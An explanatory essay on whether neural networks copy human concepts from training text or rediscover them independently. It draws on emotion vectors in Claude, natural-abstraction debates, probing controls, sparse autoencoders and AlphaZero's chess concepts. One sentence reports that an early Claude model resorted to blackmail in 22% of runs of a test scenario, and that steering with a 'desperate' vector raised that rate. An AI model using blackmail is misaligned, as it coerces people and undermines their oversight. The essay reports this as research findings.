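# Telling apart human concepts a model copied from data and concepts it rediscovered

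## What it means for a model to copy or rediscover a concept

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of human writing. Researchers who examine their inner workings often find patterns that match human concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported such patterns for 171 emotions in one of the company's Claude models. The patterns influence what the model does, but their origin is less clear. Human writing is full of emotion words and of people acting on their emotions, so the model may have copied the concepts from it. But some human concepts may be so useful for prediction or action that a learner would arrive at them without human examples. Researchers have tried to separate these two explanations by studying programs that learn games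 by playing against themselves, simulated agents that invent their own signals, and language models whose training text lacks a chosen idea.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit weights the numbers it receives from other units, combines them, and passes on the result. The layout of the units and their connections is the network's architecture. A procedure called training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with a target and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns this during pretraining, from a collection of texts called its training corpus. In a later stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and keeps to a certain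 character.

A concept here is a distinction that groups cases together and guides prediction or action, such as "even number", "fear" or the chess player's "passed pawn". A representation is the pattern of activity or weights that encodes something in a network. A person and a network can share a concept but encode it in completely different ways.

### Emotion concepts in a Claude model

Sofroniew and colleagues found the emotion patterns by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories, for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity from the 50th token of each story onward. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over all its stories and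 subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is a vector, a long list of numbers that represents how the network's activity shifts when a text involves, say, desperation. Finally, they removed the components that also vary a great deal in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than wording. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and the researchers change only the number of milligrams. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the study, reports that as the dose rises toward a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

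They also affect the model's preferences and behavior. Researchers can add a vector to a network's internal activity while it runs, which is called steering. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by an average of 212 points on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303 points. For comparison, helping to defraud elderly people scored 583 on this scale, and receiving someone's trust in an important matter scored 2,465. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in a test scenario that gave it the opportunity, and steering with "desperate" raised that rate.

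The concepts are in the model and they matter, and their vectors are also arranged in a human-like way. Psychologists commonly describe emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are, and the two main directions of variation among the vectors line up with human ratings of those dimensions (correlations of 0.81 and 0.66, over the 45 emotions that also appear in a human study). Sofroniew and colleagues attribute these parallels to training on human text. They expect that a much simpler model of word statistics would produce a similar arrangement from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone.

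They also conclude that the emotion representations largely come from pretraining. The emotion vectors respond in broadly similar ways before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. This comparison shows when the concepts arose, but not whether the model needed human descriptions of emotions to form them, because both versions were pretrained on the same human text. The researchers' explanation for why a model would represent emotions combines two ideas. One is that pretraining text constantly describes emotions. The other is that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so keeping track of frustration would help a model predict the next sentence even if nobody had ever written the word "frustrated".

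### Copied, reconstructed and rediscovered

The passed pawn in chess helps to distinguish the possibilities. A pawn is "passed" when no enemy pawn is ahead of it on its own file or a neighbouring file, so no enemy pawn can stop it from reaching the far end of the board. Suppose several networks represent this concept.

A concept is copied if a network has it because its training data state it, label it or use it openly. A network trained on chess manuals that define and discuss passed pawns has a copied concept. A concept is reconstructed if the data never state it and the network learns it from traces left by people who had it. For example, a network might learn the concept of a passed pawn from records of human games that contain only moves, because the players knew the concept and so pushed these pawns forward and worked to block them. A concept is rediscovered if it forms from a task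 or environment without traces of human use of it. The concept of a passed pawn would be rediscovered if it turned up in a network that received only the rules and played against itself, as AlphaZero did.

Reconstruction is the possibility that is easiest to overlook. Imagine deleting every sentence that mentions fear from a training corpus. The people in the remaining text still run, whisper and check the lock twice. The stories from the Claude study give an idea of how much survives: the emotion words were off limits, and the stories still produced a distinct vector for each emotion. (The model that read them had already learned from unfiltered text, so the study does not show that a model could build the concepts from such stories alone.)

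A model may copy a concept that it could also have formed on its own. A child who hears from a teacher that every other number is even might otherwise have noticed the pattern a week later. How a particular model acquired a concept is therefore a separate question from whether a learner without human data would form it. The first question matters for Anthropic's suggestion to shape a model's emotion representations by choosing pretraining text that shows healthy ways of handling emotion, because the plan's prospects depend on how far the representations follow the text. The second helps predict which concepts will form in systems that learn mostly from their own experience.

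### How human concepts get into a system

To call a concept rediscovered, a researcher has to rule out the ways people might have supplied it, of which there are at least six.

- Texts contain explicit statements. A textbook defines even numbers, and a novelist writes that a character is afraid.
- People attach labels. A network that learns to reproduce the tag "apple" on photographs learns where people draw the line around apples.
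- Words occur in patterns, even where nobody explains them. The "sad" vector in Claude makes words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely, and these are words that tend to appear near "sad" in human writing.
- Data follow human conventions. People write numbers in base ten, so all multiples of ten end in the same digit, and a network that reads digits meets a grouping that has no special standing among the quantities themselves.
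- Somebody chooses the task and the data. People decide which game a program plays and what counts as winning, and photographers tend to put the apple in the middle of the picture, whole and in focus.
- Somebody designs the network. An architecture makes some distinctions easy to learn and others hard, and engineers keep the architectures that do well on problems people care about.

No experiment removes all of these human influences, but Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, go further than most. To test whether agents can develop signals about themselves without inheriting the idea from people, they train small agents from scratch. They avoid language models, which might use the word "I" merely because it is a regularity of human text. Even so, they describe their agents' exposure to human language as "minimal" rather than zero, because people designed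 the environment, the architecture and the reward. In one of their main findings, the agents learn to detect when a message has come back different from what they meant to send, but they can do so only because the experimenters built the environment to echo the message back to them.

Rediscovery, as defined here, requires that the model had no human traces of the concept in question, but the model can still have learned from other human input. Human sources differ greatly in how much of a concept they convey. A definition conveys the whole concept. The rules of chess are a human invention too, but they mention only pawns, files and captures, so a learner has to work out for itself that some pawns deserve special treatment.

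### Would other learners form the same concepts?

The most ambitious reason to expect rediscovery is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, starts from the observation that most of the detail in a physical system has no influence on things far away from it. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but someone who wants to predict what the gas will do to its surroundings can manage with its temperature and a few similar quantities. In symbols, let X be the complete state of a system, Y something far away, and f(X) a short summary of X. The summary is a good abstraction if

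P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

that is, if further detail about X hardly improves the prediction of Y for anyone who already knows f(X). The same f should work for many different Y. Wentworth argues that summaries like this must exist fairly often, since science could not work otherwise.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the idea into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that such short summaries exist for most physical systems. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. Some of these claims can be true without the others. There might be good summaries that people never use, and two learners might arrive at the same summaries for reasons that have little to do with the world.

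*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, starts from that last possibility and makes a weaker claim, that learners facing similar pressures in similar environments form similar abstractions. The analogy is to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but nearly the same shape, because all of them had to move fast through water without wasting energy. The shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look nothing like sharks. On this view, agreement between learners is real and often useful, but it can disappear when the architecture or training changes. The post argues that most of the evidence for natural abstractions, and for the related Platonic representation hypothesis, fits the weaker claim equally well.

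The post's best example comes from image recognition. An ordinary image classifier correctly labels a photograph of an apple, but if a little carefully computed noise is added, barely visible to a person, it confidently labels the same image a toaster. The network's concept of an apple matched the human one on ordinary photographs but was a different concept. The post describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Fooling these classifiers took changes that a person can interpret. For example, to turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. The training data were still images from the internet, but the constraint on the network made its concepts more human.

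Other critics think that the concepts a learner forms depend almost entirely on the learner. In a published conversation, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) asked Wentworth whether the pressure of a gas is a natural summary or one that suits observers with certain senses and goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* develops the objection with a thought experiment about a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it between black and white. It earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels and needs no concepts. If long programs are penalised, a shorter one that sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half" should win out. If the points are instead awarded for white pixels around the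 rim and black pixels in the middle, "top half" becomes useless and a learner should form "rim" and "middle" in its place, even though the grid and the player's view of it have not changed.

The post concludes that two learners will share abstractions if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, and that a hypothesis with so many conditions risks becoming trivial. In the comments, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis agreed that similar environments are necessary but argued that similar senses are not, because people cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once human capabilities had grown enough. The defender added that differences in goals and constraints should not matter either, provided that the learner acquires fairly general abilities. On this view, a narrow or weak learner will use only some of the natural abstractions,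 depending on its situation, but the hypothesis would be in doubt if capable, general learners still ended up with different abstractions.

A comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes what is probably the most important point on this side, that the pressures that matter are close to universal. Every learner gains from good predictions, and every physical learner has limited time and space to make them in. A player with unlimited memory can exist only in a thought experiment. This answers the part of the pixel game that relies on memory, but it is a weaker answer to the part about scoring, where both players have limited memory and still sort the pixels differently. For that part, the defender has to appeal to generality. The hypothesis then makes its firmest predictions about broad and capable learners, but most of the experiments that keep human traces out use small, specialised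 ones.

The disagreement matters little for some concepts and a great deal for others, as apples, arithmetic and "good" show. An apple has something like 10^25 degrees of freedom, but a handful of variables such as position and momentum are enough for most purposes. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore predicts that nearly every capable learner in a world with apples will treat them as objects. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts the general concept of a solid body almost everywhere, including in animal brains and video compression software, but the specific concept of an apple only in learners that study Earth or human data. Those who stress the observer's role think even this depends on the observer's equipment and interests. A creature that knew the world only by smell, for example, would presumably group the fruit in a bowl differently.

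The camps nearly agree about arithmetic. Someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 does not need separate facts for sheep, coins and photons, and the convergent abstraction post predicts that aliens under the same physics would have discovered this too. An advocate of observer-dependence could reply that a mind with unlimited memory would not need this shortcut, but no such mind exists, so the reply has few consequences.

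Supporters of natural abstractions disagree about whether goodness is one. Wentworth's 2021 post claims only that the things people care about are natural abstractions, which leaves open whether goodness is one too. The commenter who defended universal pressures guesses that goodness, at least as people know it, is not a natural abstraction, but allows that it might be one for a learner whose job is to predict people. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange on this question, the AI safety researcher davidad maintains that the leading language models grasped the natural abstraction of goodness somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while earlier models had only mirrored human values. The other participant, Gabriel Alfour, holds that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction. Alfour points out that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and suspects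 that people elicit answers that reflect their own psychology.

The danger for the convergent abstraction hypothesis is that, as with the toaster, a model's idea of goodness could match the human one in all the familiar cases but diverge from it once a powerful system starts to optimise for it. davidad reports that conversations with language models over the past year restored his confidence. But those models learned from a vast amount of human moral writing, so it would be hard to tell from conversation whether a model had found something natural or had thoroughly absorbed human opinion.

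### Why an ordinary language model cannot settle the question

Bayes' rule makes this difficulty precise. For a given concept, let R be the hypothesis that a learner without human traces would form it, and C the hypothesis that such a learner would not. The odds of R against C after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability if R is true to its probability if C is true. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, and the last column gives the probability of R after the observation, starting from 50%.

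| Observation | Probability if R | Probability if C | Ratio | R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept found in an ordinary language model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Concept found in a self-play system | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
| Concept not found in a self-play system | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 30% |

An ordinary language model will very probably have the concept under either hypothesis, since even under C it can copy the concept from people. Finding the concept there therefore changes the probability by about one percentage point. This holds for the emotion vectors in Claude, however well the researchers measured them. More measurements of the same kind would not help much, because they would all be of models trained on human text.

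Self-play, in which a system learns from games it plays against itself or tasks it sets for itself, removes most opportunities for copying. This lowers the probability of finding the concept under C to 0.05, which is why a positive result is strong evidence for R. A negative result is weaker evidence, favouring C by about 2.4 to 1. Even if R is true, the system may fail to form the concept because it is too small, its training stopped too early, or the game doesn't reward the concept. As in the argument about observers, R is incomplete until someone specifies the learner, its environment and its goal, since a concept that is useless for winning at chess may be essential for finding food.

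The ratio of 12 also depends on how well the experiment keeps human concepts out. If some of the training positions came from human games, raising the probability of finding the concept under C to 0.30, the ratio would drop from 12 to 2. An unreliable test also lowers the ratio. If a test gives a positive result for a passed-pawn concept in almost any network, even an untrained one, then a positive result is about as likely under C as under R, and the ratio falls to roughly 1.

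## Measuring whether the concept is in the model

Most experiments on where concepts come from compare a network that had access to human evidence for a concept with one that had less or none. Researchers measure how strongly the concept is present in each network, often using a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict the concept from the network's internal activity.

### How a probe works

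For example, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models group numbers by their last digit. The models receive each number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so their input doesn't include the separate digits of a number like 437.

The researcher starts with labelled cases, here the 1,000 numbers with their last digits. The next step is to record the network's activity for each case as a vector h. A linear probe then computes a score for each class k,

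score_k = w_k · h + b_k,

and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's own numbers, w_k and b_k, and leaves the network alone. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on cases that it did not see in training. Fu and colleagues split the numbers into ten parts, trained the probe on nine and tested it on the tenth, until every part had served as the test once. They repeated this with three random seeds.

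The held-out cases matter because a probe can memorise its training cases. Memorising that 437 ends in 7 doesn't help it with 867. If the probe still gets 867 right, the network's activations must be arranged so that one simple rule covers both.

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across concepts, because guessing works better when there are fewer classes. With T equally common classes, a guess is right 1/T of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

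κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Kappa (κ) is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. If a probe for the last digit, which has ten classes, reaches an accuracy of 0.55, then κ = (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The same accuracy on odd versus even numbers would give a kappa of only 0.1.

Researchers tend to prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe might work out the concept by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends using the simplest probe that works. It also warns against treating a low score as proof that the concept is absent, since the network may encode it in a form the probe cannot detect.

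### Controls for a misleading score

A probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. Random weights scramble the input but rarely destroy the information in it, so different words still produce different activity, and the probe can learn which activity goes with the concept. To correct for this, researchers make the same measurement on an untrained baseline, a network with the same architecture but random weights, and attribute only the difference in results to training.

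*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar effect with BERT, an older language model. After all of BERT's weights were randomised, a probe could still extract some information about whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probing for many concepts in many layers also carries the same risk of false positives as the salmon study. With 100 concepts, 20 layers and the usual 5% threshold, about 100 of the 2,000 tests would come out positive by chance.

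A probe on the raw input catches another error, crediting the network with a concept that could already be read from its input. If a network receives numbers digit by digit, the last digit is part of the input, so finding it in the network's activity shows only that the network passed it on. Similarly, a probe might be able to count chess pieces directly from the encoded board given to a program such as AlphaZero. A concept is interesting when a probe reads it more accurately from the network's activity than from the input.

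Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or adjective, from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. Most words in the test sentences had also occurred in the training sentences, so a probe could succeed by recognising "table" and remembering that it is usually a noun. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. The tags had no relation to language, so the probe could learn them only by memorising which tag went with each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

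| Activity probed | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer gains a tenth of a percentage point over the linear one on real tags, but it also learns the random tags almost perfectly, so its high score says little about ELMo. The random tags also clear up a puzzle about the second layer. On real tags, that layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points, which might suggest that training taught it nothing about parts of speech. But the random tags show that individual words are harder to recognise there. To do equally well on the real tags, the probe must be relying on something that ELMo learned. (The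 untrained network received word vectors from the trained ELMo, so even this baseline was not free of learning.)

A weakness of selectivity is that it assumes only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that obtains the labels by prompting the language model. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. This problem hardly arises with the last digits of unseen numbers, because random labels for unseen numbers can't be memorised.

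### Decodable and used

A concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's activity, and used if the network's output depends on it. A concept must guide prediction or action, so a decodable pattern that does not affect the network's output is not a concept.

To test for use, researchers change the representation and watch the behaviour, as in the steering of Claude's emotion vectors or the interventions on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game. One method, amnesic probing, removes what the probe found. If w is the direction along which a probe reads a two-way distinction, the altered activity is

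h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w.

This leaves h′ with no component along w, so the probe's output is the same for every input. If the network now performs worse on a task that needs the concept, and removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the network was probably using the concept. In another method, activation patching, researchers copy the relevant part of the network's activity on one input into its run on another and check whether the output changes to match.

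In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a wide gap between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses. They trained small networks on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth. Removing that information from the networks' activity did not lower accuracy. But cutting the single link through which the network gets information from the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random link.

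Other interventions in the same study, however, suggest that the nesting depth helps direct the network's attention to the right bracket. Barez and colleagues note more generally that unchanged behaviour does not prove that information is unused, because a network may keep a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, using a probe for truth and falsehood in Gemma, one of Google's open models. The researchers split the probe's direction into finer components. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing a random set changed 1%. Models can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports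 this in image-recognition networks that count objects, where some activity in the middle layers affected the count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from it. In the last layer, the probe could read the count from the same image regions, but changing the activity there no longer affected the answer.

Even a clear effect on behaviour does not show that a representation is about a particular concept. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for grammar-error detectors by comparing a model's activity on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, that differ in one word. When they removed the components that responded more to the errors, the ungrammatical sentences generally became more probable, as expected if those components detect errors. But the probability of the grammatical sentences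 usually changed too. Across 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in one model (GPT-2) passed all three of their tests with statistical significance. Most of the supposed error detectors seem to have responded to something broader, such as how natural a sentence sounds.

### How much of a concept survives

To compare a model that had human evidence for a concept with one that did not, it helps to put their scores on a common scale. The retained share is

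(score without human evidence − untrained score) / (full score − untrained score).

Suppose a probe scores 80 on a fully trained model, 50 on a model trained without the human evidence, and 20 on an untrained one. The retained share is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, so half of what training added remains without the human evidence. Accuracy and kappa give the same share, because kappa only shifts and stretches the accuracy scale, and both changes cancel in the fraction. The score can also come from a test of behaviour.

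Removing the evidence for a concept also makes the corpus smaller, and a model trained on less text may do worse at everything. For a fair comparison, researchers can train another model on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. If that model scores 70 in the example above, then 70 is the right "full score", and the retained share rises to 30/50, or 0.6. Researchers can also test an unrelated concept. If filtering out fear lowers the score for colours as much as the score for fear, the filter has probably just produced a worse model.

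A weak model can also make the retained share too low because it may learn a concept readily from textbooks but lack the capacity to piece it together from scattered hints. A larger model trained on the same filtered text could do so. A low share in one model therefore may not hold for much more capable ones.

The retained share can also mislead when scores are near the ceiling. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the second layer of ELMo scored 96.6 and the untrained network 96.3, which leaves a denominator of 0.3. A filtered model that scored 96.5 would have a retained share of 0.67, but one that scored 96.2 would have −0.33, and the difference between those two scores could easily be noise. The retained share can also obscure a real loss. If the full model gets 99.9% right, the filtered one 99% and the untrained one 50%, the retained share is 0.98, although the filtered model makes ten times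 as many mistakes as the full one. A harder test would help in both cases.

None of this shows where the surviving part came from. A retained share of 0.5 could mean that the model rediscovered the concept, reconstructed it from human traces, or copied it from passages the filter missed.

### Finding only what one looks for

Every probe needs labels, and people choose them, so a researcher who tests only for human concepts can find only human concepts. Probes can therefore test whether a given human concept is in a network, but these results don't support conclusions about the network's concepts as a whole. For example, if a game-playing program relies on 1,000 concepts and a researcher tests it for 50 human concepts and finds 40, the program has 80% of the concepts on the list, but those may be only 4% of the concepts it uses.

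Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks researchers have been too quick to see human concepts in networks. For Freiesleben, a network represents a concept only if some part of the network becomes active when the concept applies, and removing or changing that part changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. The evidence that networks learn human concepts in this sense is mixed. Networks trained on one task adapt well to others, so they must learn something general, and some image classifiers have been shown to rely on colour to recognise fire engines. But classifiers also make errors like mistaking an apple for a toaster, which suggests that they use other cues, such as the fine texture of a sweater, that can be perfectly reliable in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human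 and non-human concepts, and speculates that far more of the useful ones are non-human.

Freiesleben is most sceptical of claims that a single unit stands for a concept. In a well-known study of image classifiers, the best examples shown overlapped by at most 30% with the regions people marked, and an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". In a follow-up, removing units that matched a concept reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

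Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list the belief that networks "accidentally learn human concepts" among the misconceptions of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable. They argue that common training methods push networks to spread information over many units, and that units that respond to wings often matter little for recognising birds. They add that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate and handle many tasks, whereas a classifier has a single task and can take shortcuts.

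The first two reasons count more against single units than against concepts. Claude's emotion vectors are directions across many units, and they pass both of Freiesleben's tests, since they respond to emotional situations and steering with them changes behaviour. The argument from communication doesn't apply to language models in the same form, because they learn from texts in which people communicate, but this is a reason to expect them to copy human concepts. The argument still applies to a network that learns alone.

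### Looking without a list

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular way to look for concepts without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild another network's activity x from a large stock of directions d_j:

x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps nearly all the z_j at zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will then correspond to one thing the network represents. The number of features can be very large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 for a single layer of a small Gemma model.

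Nobody has to supply a list of concepts, but people still decide how many features to allow and how sparse to make them. They also have to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most or having a language model do so. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a representation from interpreting it. A researcher could locate a feature, measure when it is active and show how it affects the output, yet have no human concept that describes it. Researchers who keep only the features that are easy to name reintroduce the bias towards human concepts.

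Results from Korznikov and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the features are the network's own. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and tried to recover them with four kinds of sparse autoencoder. Three of the four found only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although these autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real language models, they compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed key parts at random values or kept them close to their starting values. The altered versions scored nearly as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better when used to edit facts stored in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

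Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that, in many settings, autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on trained language models and on models with random weights. A feature that somebody can label "legal language" may therefore reflect patterns in the input text, so it needs an untrained baseline as much as any probe does. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that changing only an autoencoder's random starting point yields a partly different set of features, and that many of the features found in only one run are easy to interpret. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

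Another approach is to give the model a new word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post on work by Hewitt, Geirhos, Tafjord and Kim, describes how they froze a small Gemma model and trained only the vector for an invented word, using a set of very terse, one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu produced a recipe of a few clipped words. The English phrase "single-sentence" did not produce the same terse tone. A researcher using a dictionary would not have thought to test "lack" as a word for brevity, but people had still picked the terse answers that defined the concept, and they recognised the result because they were looking for brevity.

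## Systems that learn by playing themselves

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess without seeing any human games. It starts with the rules and a network of random weights, and learns everything else by playing against itself. If it ends up with human chess concepts, it cannot have copied them from players or reconstructed them from their games.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The search explores possible continuations, spending most of its time on moves to which the network assigns high probabilities. It uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches and revises the move probabilities based on these evaluations.

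Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, using the search to choose its moves.
2. For each position, it stores the search's revised move probabilities, π, and the final result of the game, z.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

   L = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a,

   where p_a is the network's own probability for move a. (The full formula has another term that keeps the weights small.) The first part penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.
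4. The updated network takes over the self-play games, and the cycle starts again.

The first games are random, but some end in checkmate, which gives the network a little information about which positions lead to wins. Because the search looks ahead, its move probabilities are usually slightly better than the network's, and the network learns to match them.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in a network that had gone through a million training steps of this kind. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote human chess knowledge into its evaluation function. This function scores a position by adding up terms such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king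 safety, threats and space. The study's longer preprint, released under the same title in 2021, lists 93 Stockfish concepts. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player has two bishops, has a passed pawn, or is facing checkmate in one move.

They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's activity after each of its 20 blocks of layers. For every concept, every block and many saved copies of the network from different stages of training, they trained a separate linear probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. The probes were sparse, which means that training minimised

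error + λ Σ |w_i|,

where the w_i are the probe's weights and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty forces the probe to find the concept in a small part of the network's activity. For concepts with a range of values, the probe's score was

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²,

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

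Only the probes learned from the human games, so the games did not influence AlphaZero. But using these games means the results apply to the kinds of positions people reach.

Stockfish's total score was one of the most complex concepts on the list. Early in training the probes could hardly predict it, but from 64,000 steps onward they reached an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks. The probes were also accurate on whether a player can capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. McGrath and colleagues published most of these results as plots of accuracy over training time and network depth. In these plots, Stockfish's overall score for threats was harder to predict than the specific threats, and accuracy for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. The weakest results disproportionately involved pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour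 of square as the player's only bishop. The probing method may partly explain this, because a concept that depends on many pawns needs more weights and so incurs a larger penalty.

As controls, the researchers trained probes on the raw input, on the untrained network and on random labels. The probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. For many real concepts, probes on the input and the untrained network scored low, so training must have made those concepts easier to read. The number of pieces each side has was an exception, because a probe can read it directly from the encoded board, but the difference in material between the two sides became predictable only after training. A second training run, from different random weights, gave very similar results.

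These probes show that AlphaZero's activity correlates with a concept, but McGrath and colleagues caution that the network may represent something else that accompanies the concept. An intervention could help distinguish the two, but chess concepts are difficult to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger would also put the king in check.

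The researchers did find that the network's judgments of positions follow human concepts. They fitted a simple formula that predicts v, the network's evaluation of a position, from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The rules of chess don't assign values to pieces. AlphaZero learned these values because they help to predict who wins.

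### What it learned first

Material and space were the first concepts to help predict the network's evaluation, at about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000 steps and became much more important from about 32,000, when the probes' accuracy also rose sharply for many concepts. Kramnik's impressions, which McGrath and colleagues collected before showing him their other results, fit this order. The copy of the network saved at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the copy saved at 16,000, and Kramnik attributed this mainly to a better grasp of material. He thought the next copy's main advantage was its understanding of king safety.

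Human beginners also learn about material first, but AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. This variety can be measured in bits. Always playing the same move gives 0 bits, and choosing evenly among White's 20 possible first moves gives log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started at 4.32 and fell to an average of 2.86. Recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 have 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87. The comparison is imperfect, since the historical records mostly show relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

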